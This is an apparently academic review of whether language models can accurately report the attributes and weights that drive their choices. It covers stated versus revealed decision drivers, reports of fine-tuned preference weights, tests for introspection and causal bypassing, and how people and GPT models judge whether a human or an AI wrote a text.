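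It isn't clear why reasoning helps. A model that writes a chain of thought can compare the attributes there, settle on one and repeat it in the answer. Reasoning may also lead the model to a different decision, based on weights that are easier to report. Freedman and Toni fitted new weights for each setting, so each comparison is fair, but the comparisons don't show which explanation is right.

### Near-ties and inconsistent answers

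A mismatch between reasons and weights can have causes other than poor self-knowledge. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, a study of how people rate chatbots' answers, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) point out that people may also judge inconsistently, or that researchers may measure something other than what people meant. Both possibilities apply to Freedman and Toni's models.

Calling one attribute "most important" means little when two attributes contribute almost equally. If efficacy contributes 1.02 and safety 0.98, a small error in either estimated weight could change which one appears to drive the choice. A model that names safety would count as wrong even though it had described its decision quite well.

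Freedman and Toni sorted answers by the gap between the two largest contributions to the option the model chose. The named attribute differed from the driver in 42.0% of answers in the quarter with the smallest gaps and 11.0% in the quarter with the largest. For the scoring method, the figures were 55.3% and 18.8%.

Near-ties therefore probably explain many of the mismatches, but not all of them. Some of the fall from 42.0% to 11.0% must come from cases where only one attribute favours the chosen option. These cases tend to be in the quarter with the largest gaps, and they are easier because there is only one sensible reason to give.

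Inconsistency is a less convincing explanation. The attributes that models named for the same problem agreed only 62.4% of the time, so the reports were noisy. But if random error were the main problem, a model's most common answer across the 12 versions and repetitions should be more accurate than a single answer. This was true for choices, where the most common answer matched the prediction in 87.0% of problems. For attributes, the most common answer matched the driver in only 57.2% of problems, no better than the 61.0% for single answers. So the attribute a model names most often is frequently not the driver.

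The scoring method gave more consistent answers than direct questions did. Its choices for the same problem agreed 83.8% of the time and its attributes 68.7%. But its most common attribute matched the driver in only 56.4% of problems, so consistency in naming an attribute does not show that the attribute predicts the choice.

### Taking an attribute away

Freedman and Toni also tested the revealed drivers by changing the options. In one version, they removed an attribute from the prompt. In the other, they rated both options medium on that attribute, so that it favoured neither.

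In the invented pair of drugs, making efficacy equal lowers the total from 1.1 to −0.1 and the probability of choosing A from 0.75 to about 0.48. Making safety equal lowers the total only to 0.3 and the probability to about 0.57. If the behavioural model is right, the language model should switch to drug B more often when efficacy is made equal than when safety is.

The researchers ran the test without extended reasoning on GPT-5-mini for drugs, Qwen for policy and Ministral for software. Making an attribute equal generally changed more choices when that attribute had a larger estimated weight. Making effectiveness equal changed 46.0% of Qwen's choices, and making reliability equal changed 38.0% of Ministral's. Each was the attribute with the largest estimated weight in its setting.

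The most useful cases are the 314 in which the model had named one attribute and the behavioural model had identified another. The researchers changed each of the two attributes in turn and counted how often the choice changed:

| Change to the options | Revealed driver | Attribute the model named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attribute removed | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Attribute made equal | 59.6% | 30.6% |

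When the attribute an AI model named differed from the one the behavioural model identified, the behavioural model's attribute was usually the better guide to what would change the choice. Estimation error and near-ties can't explain this result, because the two columns should be about the same if the behavioural model were no more accurate than the AI models' reports.

The figures may overstate how much the named attributes influenced the choices. Choices for the same problem differed about 27% of the time across its versions and repetitions, so some would probably have changed even if the researchers had not altered the options. This noise affects both columns, which makes the difference between them more reliable than either rate.

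### When contributions do not simply add up

The behavioural model assumes that each attribute contributes separately and that every step has equal weight. A language model might instead reject any drug with low safety and otherwise choose by efficacy. The difference between low and medium safety would then decide the choice, while the difference between medium and high would have no effect. The behavioural model treats both differences as a one-step lead.

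Evidence suggests that language models do combine attributes in ways that a simple sum misses. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), twelve models each chose among five hotels in thousands of trials. A guest rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 raised a hotel's chance of being recommended by about 32 percentage points on average. The effect was larger when the rating came from more reviews, which a formula with a single weight for the rating would not capture.

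Freedman and Toni tried two more flexible formulas. One allowed a two-step lead to count for more or less than twice a one-step lead. The other looked at each combination of leads on the four attributes and how often the model had chosen A when that combination came up. Their results were almost identical to those of the original formula:

| Formula | Agreement on choice | Agreement on attribute | Same driver as original formula |
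| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 80.4% | 61.0% | – |
| Flexible steps | 80.5% | 60.9% | 96% |
| Combinations | 80.6% | 60.5% | 93% |

The results therefore don't depend on the exact formula, but this only partly answers the objection. All three formulas use differences between the options, so they treat medium against low the same as high against medium. The third also has too little data, with only 400 training pairs for the 464 possible combinations in which each option has an advantage. When a combination has few answers, the third formula relies on the second formula's prediction.

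A weighted sum of attributes can predict a language model's choices accurately even if the model doesn't combine the attributes that way. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) notes that simple weighted sums fit people's judgments well even when people combine cues in more complicated ways.

Removing an attribute is a better test because it doesn't depend on a formula. If low safety had ruled out drug B, rating both drugs medium on safety could make the model choose it. However, *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that changing one attribute at a time can't detect interactions. Suppose drug A is better on both efficacy and safety, and either advantage would be enough for the model to choose it. Making the drugs equal on only one of these attributes wouldn't change the choice, so both attributes would look unimportant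 even though together they decided it.

In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) deal with this by adding the reverse test. They change one factor to see whether the decision changes, which measures how *necessary* the factor is. They also keep that factor and hide the others to see whether the decision stays the same, which measures how *sufficient* it is. In the example, neither efficacy nor safety is necessary, but each is sufficient.

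They ran these tests on newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, without fitting a behavioural model. In one task, a model matched a client with one of 13 financial advisors and ranked the three facts about the client that it said had influenced it most. This ranking correlated at 0.35 on average with both necessity and sufficiency. On each measure, a fact the model left out scored higher than the weakest of the three it named in about 58% of cases.

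The 58% figure makes the model's selection look worse than it was, because it compares the best of the 15 facts the model left out with the worst of the three it named. Each score also came from only three trials, so one of the 15 was likely to score highly by luck. The three named facts had an average necessity of 0.584, compared with 0.561 for the best three the model left out. The researchers picked those best three by their scores afterwards, so the model's own selection did fairly well.

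Extended reasoning helped here too, reducing how often GPT-5.4 left out a more sufficient fact from 76% of cases without it to 40% at the highest reasoning effort. The model's ranking of the three facts did not improve as steadily.

The necessity and sufficiency tests often ranked the three facts a model named in different orders. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model. There may therefore be more than one correct answer when a model is asked for the "most important" attribute, even when no attributes are nearly tied.

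### Influences that are not on the list

Models can also leave out an influence that they would have no good reason to mention. The hotel experiment varied the hotels' attributes and their order in the list, and asked each model to explain its choice in its own words. The models generally mentioned an attribute more often when it had more effect on their choices, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.85 across the models. But a hotel's place in the list accounted for about 4% of the total influence, and no model mentioned it in more than 0.7% of its reasons. One model mentioned chain membership in 55% of its reasons, although that attribute accounted for only 2% of the influence across all twelve models.

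*Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) reports more serious omissions from models' stated reasons. Models recommended doctors whose names suggested a Hispanic woman 5.7 percentage points more often than doctors whose names suggested a white man, but they mentioned gender and ethnicity in at most 0.03% of their reasons each.

Freedman and Toni's test could not have detected omissions like these, because the prompt told models to give one of the listed attributes as their reason. A model that picked drug A because it came first still had to write "efficacy", "adherence", "safety" or "durability". Showing each drug equally often as A and as B keeps a preference for one position from distorting the weights, but the preference can still affect individual choices.

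## Whether models can report the weights they use

A model that names the wrong attribute when explaining one choice may still be able to report roughly how much each attribute affects its decisions over many choices. To test this, researchers ask the model to assign each attribute a numerical weight, then compare those weights with the ones they estimate from its choices.

A model could report its weights accurately without having any special access to them. Most people like homes that are large, quiet and cheap. A model trained on people's writing probably chooses such homes and can also report that people like them, so it could describe its own weights fairly well by describing most people's. It could also infer its weights from its earlier choices. If its last 20 choices are still in the conversation and it took the quieter home in 18 of them, it can use them to infer that it gives weight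 to quiet, as any reader could.

### Weights that common sense can't predict

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave models random preferences to rule out both explanations. They made up 100 agents, each of which chose between options of one kind. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. A negative weight means the agent prefers less of that attribute.

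An agent picks whichever option has the higher score:

score = sum of (weight × attribute value)

Each attribute value runs from 0 to 1. Suppose Macbeth gives floor area a weight of 80 and ceiling height a weight of −60, leaving aside the other three attributes. A large condo (0.9) with high ceilings (0.8) scores 72 − 48 = 24. A smaller one (0.5) with low ceilings (0.1) scores 40 − 6 = 34. Macbeth therefore chooses the smaller condo, which someone relying on common sense would not predict.

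The researchers then *fine-tuned* GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, meaning they trained the finished models further on a narrow set of examples. The examples were 50 choices by each agent, 5,000 in total, and did not include the weights. Each model then made 50 new choices for every agent. The weights estimated from these choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had largely learned the agents' preferences.

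To collect the reports, the researchers showed each model further pairs of options and asked only how heavily it weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100. Every report came from a fresh conversation, which left the model no earlier choices to reread. The researchers averaged ten reports per agent and compared them with the estimated weights:

| Correlation between reported and estimated weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
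| --- | --- | --- |
| Instilled weights, reports from the untrained versions | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Instilled weights, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Instilled weights, after training in self-report as well | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing weights, before training in self-report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing weights, after training in self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The untrained versions help test whether the models could simply have guessed their weights. Fine-tuning was imperfect, so the models might have kept some of their usual preference for high ceilings, which common sense could have predicted. The untrained versions' near-zero correlations show that common sense predicted very little. The fine-tuned models did much better, though a correlation of 0.54 means that their reports accounted for only about 29% of the variation in the weights (0.54 squared).

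Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models to report weights. They gave the models the correct answers for half of the agents, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to about 0.75. Since every agent's weights were random, the models could not have inferred the answers for some agents from the answers for others.

Plunkett and colleagues point out that this is close to the best result for people, about 0.80. The comparison is rough because the human figure, from Morris and colleagues' study of homes, is an average of each person's correlation, while the models' figure pools 500 weights from 100 agents. The people also had no training in self-report.

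### Preferences the models already had

In their third experiment, Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models could report preferences that no experimenter had instilled, as in ordinary use. They introduced 100 new agents, including Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, and gave no examples of the agents' choices, so the models had to rely on their own assumptions about what each agent would like. The researchers estimated the resulting weights from 100 choices per agent. Training the models to report their weights for the original agents also improved their reports for the new agents, to correlations of about 0.7 with the estimated weights.

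This is a more realistic test, but common sense could help again. A model might assume that Valjean wants cheap cereal, both when it chooses and when it reports its weights. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the first experiment with the openly available Qwen3 models and found signs of this. Before any fine-tuning, all but the smallest model reported their weights more accurately than chance. The researchers suspect that common sense shaped both the choices and the reports.

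Knowledge of what people usually like does not explain the improvement after training as easily, because the training answers were random. The training may have given the models better access to their weights, or it may have taught them to use the scale. The prompt asked "how heavily" a model had weighted each attribute but did not explain what a negative number meant. A model that strongly preferred quiet vacuum cleaners might report 80 for noise, because noise mattered a lot, when the correct answer was −80. A few dozen examples could correct that mistake and raise the correlation, even if the model had no better access to its weights than before. Explaining the minus sign in the prompt would be an easy way to check.

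It would also help to know whether GPT-4o's reports fit its own weights better than they fit GPT-4o-mini's. If they don't, the reports may describe what models generally assume about Valjean. Plunkett and colleagues describe a similar comparison for choices, an experiment by Felix Binder and others in which fine-tuned models predicted their own answers better than other models could. But a model can do that by working out what it would answer and then describing the answer, without knowing why it would answer that way.

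Outsiders often predict models' behaviour better than the models do. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares ways of predicting nine measures of models' behaviour, which cover broad tendencies such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) rather than decision weights. Models' answers to abstract questions about themselves had an average predictive score of 0.04, compared with 0.16 for generic reports. Models given a record of their own past behaviour scored 0.19, while an analyst with the same record scored 0.28. The models' self-predictions improved to 0.24 when they saw the actual test questions, which suggests that abstract questions are part of the difficulty.

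Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, show that guessing can easily be mistaken for self-knowledge. They re-examined an experiment in which a model saw sentences with labels based on its own internal activity, then predicted the labels of new sentences. The model did better than chance, but simple classifiers that saw only the sentences did at least as well. When the researchers redefined the labels so that they no longer tracked the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than if it had always given the more common label.

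### Newer models and people

In the two studies in *Worth the Weight*, 436 people and several models chose between homes with six attributes, then reported in two formats how much weight they had given each attribute. GPT-4o's reports matched its choices significantly less well than people's reports matched theirs. In the follow-up study, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were at least as accurate as people. *Worth the Weight* takes this as evidence that models gained knowledge of their own decisions fairly recently.

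The result shows that newer models can describe their weights on this task. It is less clear whether they have more self-knowledge, because homes are a familiar subject with widely shared preferences. A newer model could describe its weights better because it has learned more accurately what people want in a home, provided that its choices also follow those preferences.

More consistent choices could have the same effect. If a model often changes its mind, researchers can't estimate its weights precisely, and even a perfect report will seem inaccurate. The standard formula, assuming that the reports themselves contain no random error, is

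observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

where reliability is how closely weights estimated from one batch of choices correlate with weights estimated from another. With a reliability of 0.49, a perfect report would show a correlation of only 0.70. With a reliability of 0.81, it would show 0.90. Two models with equal self-knowledge could therefore get quite different results.

A simple way of choosing is also easier to describe, as it was for the people in Morris and colleagues' study who used a single attribute. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare models that make equally consistent choices and use the same number of attributes.

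Atkinson and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model can choose consistently without being able to report its weights accurately. They fine-tuned five sizes of Qwen3, and all five learned to choose as the agents would, with correlations of about 0.9 between estimated and intended weights. Only the largest, with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), began to report the new weights accurately.

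They then followed another run of the largest model through its training, which consisted only of choices:

| Correlation | Step 1,000 | Step 3,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated weights and intended weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Estimated weights and reported weights | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The choices improved slightly between these points, but the reports improved much more, from 0.25 to 0.83. By the formula above, a small gain in reliability could not have produced that rise, so the model must have become much better at describing its weights.

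Gemma-4, another openly available family, did not show the same delay. Among the training runs in which its largest version chose well, the accuracy of its reports varied widely, with correlations of at least 0.8 in some runs and 0.3 or below in others. The Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with negative correlations, which means they tended to report the opposite of their weights. Atkinson and colleagues can't fully explain this.

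Extended reasoning seems to help models report their weights accurately. When the researchers let the 32-billion-parameter model reason before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, without the early collapse. This was a single run, but the result is consistent with the improvement Freedman and Toni found for most of their models.

### Stored self-descriptions

Even a model that isn't guessing could report its weights accurately without drawing on whatever produces its choices. For example, fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices might teach a model to choose condos with low ceilings and, as a side effect, to say that Macbeth likes low ceilings. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say they did not test whether the models were introspecting.

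Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, call the problem *causal bypassing*. A report is *grounded* if the model gives it because of the process it describes. In causal bypassing, the experimenter's intervention causes both the process and the accurate report, but the report doesn't depend on the process. Similarly, a person who has read about a common mental shortcut may correctly say that they used it without having noticed themselves using it.

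If a model only repeats a stored description of how it decides, that description may be wrong in situations its training didn't cover. A report grounded in the model's actual decision process is more likely to stay accurate, because it should change when the process does.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a more favourable view. It cites an experiment in which researchers made a model more willing to take risks by adding a single fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. The model could still describe itself as risk-seeking, which the paper treats as evidence that such reports come at least partly from introspection. But this could also be causal bypassing, because a pattern that represents risk could push the model towards both risky options and the word "risk-seeking".

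Morris and Plunkett thought one kind of experiment might avoid the problem. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, added patterns for particular concepts, such as text in capital letters, to the internal activity of Claude models and asked whether they detected an injected thought. The models sometimes did. A pattern for capital letters has nothing to do with being injected, so it seemed unlikely to produce a "yes" directly. Morris and Plunkett later added a note that it might, because a model made more likely to talk about the concept could answer "yes" as a lead-in to it.

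Singh and colleagues tested another explanation on four openly available models. In some trials, they used only the prompt to push a model towards a concept, without directly changing its internal activity. The models often still reported an injection, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. They may have detected something unusual without being able to tell what caused it. Singh and colleagues credit Plunkett and colleagues with strong controls against guessing from the prompt, but note that the reports may reflect stored self-knowledge.

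Atkinson and colleagues looked for grounding more directly by examining the parts of the network that training had changed. If a model uses the same stored preferences to choose and to report, the same parts should matter for both tasks. The researchers trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on one new character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported its weights accurately. The researchers scored how much each part contributed to each task and compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no similarity. The average similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones.

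They then switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Models that reported their weights accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the training's effect. This is better evidence of grounding than accurate reports alone, because it shows that the two tasks depend on some of the same parts.

The groups' scores overlapped, so the evidence is still about groups rather than individual models. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", a model whose report is right but doesn't come from its decision process. The researchers built all the accurate reporters on the later version of the 32-billion-parameter model and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version, so other differences between the versions may have affected the scores. Among characters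 within the earlier version alone, similarity between the tasks correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.20).

### General weights and single decisions

A model may be able to report its general weights well and still misidentify what decided a particular choice. In Freedman and Toni's study, the attribute a model named matched the revealed driver in only 61.0% of answers. That figure doesn't contradict the correlations of about 0.75 after training, because those correlations measure how well models report their general weights.

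A high correlation can hide a mistake about which attribute matters most. Here is an invented model for the drug task:

| Attribute | Estimated weight | Reported weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficacy | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Safety | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Adherence | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Durability | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.99. But if drug A is one step better on both efficacy and safety and the model chooses it, the revealed driver is efficacy, while the model's reported weights point to safety. Near-ties like this one probably explain many of the mismatches in Freedman and Toni's study.

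Even a model that knows its weights exactly can misreport why it made a particular choice, because an attribute's contribution also depends on how much the options differ on it. If the weights are 1.2 for efficacy and 1.1 for safety, and drug A is one step better on efficacy and two steps better on safety, efficacy contributes 1.2 × 1 = 1.2 and safety contributes 1.1 × 2 = 2.2. A model that names efficacy because it usually matters most is wrong about this choice, even though it is right about its general priority. To get both right, it would have to combine its weights with the drugs' ratings.

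A model could also report its weights accurately even if the order of the options decided a particular choice, because order effects largely cancel out over many balanced choices.

The prompt in Plunkett and colleagues' experiments blurs this difference. It shows one pair of options and asks how heavily the model weighted each attribute "while making your decision", which sounds like a question about a single case. If both condos have the same ceiling height, that attribute can't have affected the choice, and 0 would be a sensible answer. But the researchers compared the reports with Macbeth's general weights, so the answer closest to −60 would count as the most accurate. A model that correctly described each decision could therefore get a lower accuracy score.

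The studies also used different models. Freedman and Toni tested small ones, including Qwen3-14B, on preferences the models already had. In Atkinson and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-14B learned new preferences well but could not report them accurately when training changed all 40 of its layers, the successive stages that process the text. Its reports were much better when training changed only the first 10, 15 or 20. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a model can describe a preference only if the network stores it early enough for later layers to put it into words. Some of the mismatches in small models may therefore be due to where the models store their preferences.

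To find out where the reports go wrong, researchers could ask one model both for its general weights and for the attribute that decided each choice. They could then multiply the reported weights by the differences between the options to see which attribute has the largest effect. If that attribute is usually the revealed driver but the model names another, the model reports its weights accurately but fails to apply them to the case. If the calculation also points to the wrong attribute, the reported weights are probably wrong. Freedman and Toni's scoring method can't separate these possibilities because it covers only how decisive each attribute was for the pair at hand.

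## Stated and actual cues when people and models judge who wrote a text

In the experiments with drugs and condos, the prompt listed the attributes. Someone deciding whether a person or a machine wrote a text has to notice the cues without such a list and explain the decision in their own words. Researchers must then code the explanation before they can compare it with the choice.

In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) asked people, GPT-4 and GPT-5 to judge who wrote a text. Each "interrogator" read a short story, a question about it and two answers, one from a person and one from a GPT model, and was instructed to pick either the human answer or the AI answer. Interrogators then rated their confidence and explained how they had decided, so their rationales are post-hoc.

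The stories come from the Strange Stories test, which psychologists use to check whether someone understands what others are thinking. A character may lie, joke or misunderstand something, and the reader has to explain what is going on. Zhao and colleagues kept only answers that earned full marks, so interrogators could not identify the AI by looking for a mistaken interpretation.

In the first set of experiments, GPT-4 wrote the AI answers, and both GPT-4 and 1,904 people acted as judges. In the second, GPT-5 wrote the AI answers, and both GPT-5 and another 1,920 people acted as judges. Each person judged a single pair. The models made as many judgments as the people did, and every pair appeared in both orders and with both instructions.

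### Three sets of weights

Psychologists have long distinguished how well a cue indicates the truth from how much a judge relies on it. For example, *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* compares the two in nurses' judgments, using a model based on the work of psychologist Egon Brunswik.

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) made the same comparison for online profiles in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*. In their three main experiments, participants correctly identified whether a person or an AI had written a profile only 50 to 52% of the time. Some of the cues they relied on were misleading. Participants were 5% more likely to attribute a profile with grammatical problems to AI, but such profiles were 15% less likely to come from AI. Jakesch and colleagues also coded participants' explanations, but used them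 mainly to find features to measure, because people's accounts of their own thinking can be unreliable.

Zhao and colleagues turned the explanations into a third set of weights. All three sets cover the same 12 features of the answers: length, detail, typos, redundancy, punctuation, readability, analytical tone, variety of vocabulary, conversational tone, emotional content, social content and factual errors.

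- Distinguishing weights come from a logistic regression that predicts which answer the person wrote.
- Decision weights come from a behavioural model that predicts which answer the interrogator picked.
- Stated weights come from the features that interrogators mentioned and whether they took each one as a sign of a human or an AI.

A positive weight means that more of the feature points to a human author, and a negative weight means that it points to AI. Here are invented weights for an interrogator who uses only three features:

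| Feature | Decision weight | Stated weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Punctuation | −2 | −2 |
| Typos | +2 | +2 |
| Detail | +1 | −1 |

This interrogator names the right features but is wrong about detail. They say that it suggests AI, when in fact more detail makes them more likely to think that a person wrote the answer. To measure such differences, Zhao and colleagues calculated the *alignment* between two sets of weights:

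alignment = sum of (weight 1 × weight 2) / (√(sum of weight 1²) × √(sum of weight 2²))

In the example, this is (4 + 4 − 1) / (3 × 3), or about 0.78. Alignment is 1 if the two sets match perfectly and −1 if every direction is reversed. The researchers also calculated the *overlap*, which uses the same formula but ignores the minus signs. Here it is 9/9, or 1, because the interrogator mentions each feature in proportion to its use. Overlap is well above zero even for unrelated weights, so the researchers compared it with its average after shuffling the features.

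### Coding the explanations

An LLM judge, GPT-4o, coded the explanations one feature at a time. It recorded whether the interrogator treated more of that feature as evidence for an AI author, as evidence for a human author, or not as evidence. It did this ten times, and a second step combined the results into a final code.

Two experimenters independently coded 379 explanations to check GPT-4o's coding. Zhao and colleagues describe these as 10% of the dataset, but they are about 5% of all 7,648 judgments by people and models. Agreement between the human coding and GPT-4o's was 0.833 on whether an explanation mentioned a feature, and 0.967 on its direction when both found a mention.

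These figures are values of Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance differently from kappa and is less sensitive to how common each category is. In the earlier example, where two coders each put 90 of 100 rationales under "safety" and agreed on 80, kappa is about −0.11 but AC1 is about 0.76. AC1 suits this study because some features rarely came up, but an AC1 of 0.833 is less impressive than a kappa of 0.833 would be.

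The researchers also used the 379 explanations to improve the coding instructions until agreement was high. The judge may therefore have been less accurate on explanations not used in those revisions.

### GPT-5 was the better judge

Zhao and colleagues measured how well interrogators told the two authors apart with a score called *sensitivity*, or d′. In the task of finding the AI answer, it compares how often interrogators said "first" when the AI answer came first (hits) and when it came second (false alarms):

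d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. An interrogator with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 2. One who says "first" 84% of the time regardless of the order has a d′ of 0, so a preference for the first answer doesn't count as skill.

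| Interrogator | d′, finding the AI answer | d′, finding the human answer | Alignment of distinguishing and decision weights, AI answer | The same, human answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People judging GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 | 0.57 | −0.76 |
| People judging GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

When asked to find GPT-5's answer, people had a d′ of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.99) and GPT-5 had a d′ of 2.09 (1.87 to 2.29). These scores are averages of d′ values calculated from eight judgments of each pair, with a correction that limits the score to about 2.6. Allowing for this, people were right roughly 65% of the time and GPT-5 roughly 90%.

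GPT-4's answers were easier for people to identify because they were longer and more repetitive than human answers and had fewer typos. A statistical model using the 12 features could pick out the human answer 98% of the time. For GPT-5's answers, this fell to 93% because the difference in length had largely disappeared, and the model relied mostly on punctuation and typos. People still gave length substantial weight, perhaps because they had learned to recognise older chatbots. Frequent chatbot users did not make this mistake when looking for the AI answer.

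GPT-4's negative score means that it usually picked the AI answer when asked for the human one. It picked longer answers more often in both tasks, so a simple explanation is that it tended to choose the longer answer whatever the question was.

The human participants in Zhao and colleagues' study were ordinary internet users, and some people are much better at judging who wrote a text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, had five such frequent users judge 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. Whole articles contain more clues than short answers about a story, but GPT-5's advantage over Zhao and colleagues' participants clearly does not extend to the best human readers.

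### People described their cues better

When it came to explaining their judgments, people did better than the models. These are the alignments between decision weights and stated weights, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Interrogator | Finding the AI answer | Finding the human answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People judging GPT-4 | 0.64 (0.59 to 0.69) | 0.62 (0.56 to 0.68) |
| GPT-4 | 0.10 (0.03 to 0.16) | 0.18 (0.12 to 0.22) |
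| GPT-5 | 0.30 (0.27 to 0.32) | 0.30 (0.27 to 0.32) |

Zhao and colleagues show the alignment for people judging GPT-5's answers only in a chart, but they report that it was significantly higher than GPT-5's in both tasks. It also can't have been higher than the overlap, because reversed directions can only lower the alignment. People's overlap was 0.54 when they looked for the AI answer and 0.67 when they looked for the human one, so their alignment must have been between 0.30 and 0.54 in the first task and between 0.30 and 0.67 in the second. Their advantage over GPT-5 may therefore have been small.

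People also look less self-aware on the overlap measure. When they looked for GPT-5's answer, the features they mentioned matched those that predicted their choices no better than chance. GPT-5's overlap was above chance in both tasks, at 0.61 and 0.64, and significantly higher than people's in that task. GPT-5 was therefore at least as good as people at naming relevant features there, but worse at saying which author those features suggested.

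Overlap adds the matches in the right direction to those in the wrong direction, while alignment subtracts the wrong from the right. GPT-5 had an overlap of 0.61 and an alignment of 0.30, so about a quarter of its overlap came from features whose direction it got wrong. For people judging GPT-4's answers, the share was 4 to 9%.

GPT-5's explanations treated a more analytical tone, higher readability and more detail as signs of AI, but its decision weights linked all three to human authors. Zhao and colleagues argue that GPT-5 had some access to how it decided, because its explanations would otherwise have matched its decision weights only by chance. But general knowledge could also produce a partial match. A model trained on claims that chatbots punctuate carefully and people make typos could give those reasons without any access to how it decided.

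The result seems to conflict with *Worth the Weight*, in which GPT-5 described its choices between homes at least as accurately as people did. But in that study, the model only had to weigh six attributes that the researchers had named.

### A correct answer can hide the cue

GPT-5's high accuracy makes it hard to tell which features it used. If it always recognised the AI answer from a turn of phrase that is not among the 12 features, its choice would match the actual author in every trial, and both regressions would produce identical weights. Punctuation would then appear to drive its choices even if it had not used punctuation to decide, because GPT-5's answers contain more of it.

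GPT-5 was right roughly 90% of the time, and much of the 0.92 alignment between its decision weights and the distinguishing weights could result from this accuracy. Its stated cues might therefore be more accurate than they look. People made more mistakes, so their decision weights are less tied to the true author and depend more on their own habits. This makes comparing stated and decision weights a fairer test for people than for GPT-5. Adding typos to GPT-5's answers or removing some of their punctuation would directly test whether those features influence its judgments.

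GPT-5 might also have recognised its own writing, because it wrote every AI answer that it judged. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found little sign of this ability. When asked whether it had written various texts, GPT-5 almost always said no, even when it had. When ten models tried to pick a text's author from a list of all ten, they did about as well as random guessing.

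But telling one AI from another is harder than telling an AI from a person, and GPT-5 seemed to avoid claiming a text unless it was sure. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) used models' internal activity to distinguish the models' own news summaries from human ones, even when the summaries were very short. So a model might respond to something familiar in its own text without being able to identify it.

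### Features outside the list

Zhao and colleagues chose their 12 features after a first look at the interrogators' explanations, so the list favours cues that people and models mention. A cue that influenced interrogators but that nobody mentioned would probably be missing from all three sets of weights.

The list also leaves out some cues that readers mention. Russell and colleagues' experts pointed most often to words that chatbots overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". Zhao and colleagues measured how varied the vocabulary was but not which words appeared. An interrogator who correctly cited "crucial" as a sign of AI would get no credit unless the coder assigned the remark to another feature.

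Even when interrogators name a listed feature, they may mean something different by it than the study does. The study defines detail as the proportion of different words in an answer that carry information, such as nouns and verbs, so "Mum told kind lie" would get the highest possible score. GPT-5 may have called the AI answer more detailed because it contained more facts, which is what the word ordinarily means. The study would still count the remark as a mistake if the human answer had a higher proportion of informative words. Readability has a similar problem, because the study measures it by word and sentence length, while a reader may call a text readable because it is well organised.

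### Cues that occur together

Decision weights are also hard to interpret when features tend to occur together. *Correlation Constraints for Regression Models*, a paper on predicting people's age from brain scans, warns that a regression may then give a large weight to a feature unrelated to the outcome.

A weight can even have the opposite sign from the overall pattern. Suppose that, on standardised scales, GPT-5's decision weights are −2 for punctuation and +0.5 for analytical tone, and that the two features have a correlation of 0.8. If punctuation stays the same, a more analytical answer seems slightly more human to GPT-5. But more analytical answers usually have denser punctuation too, so the overall relationship between analytical tone and GPT-5's verdict is

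0.5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1.1

GPT-5 would usually judge the more analytical answer to be the AI's, as its explanations state, but the study would still record a reversed cue. The form of regression Zhao and colleagues used keeps correlated features from getting extreme weights, but it doesn't remove this ambiguity. They could check for it by comparing the explanations with the overall relationship between each feature and the judgments, as well as with the regression weights.

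### Silence and averages

The stated weights depend on how many features interrogators mention. If an explanation mentions one feature, that feature gets a weight of 1 or −1. If it mentions four, each gets a quarter. Unmentioned features get 0, so a person who relied on length but wrote only about an odd typo would get the same stated weight for length as someone who ignored length.

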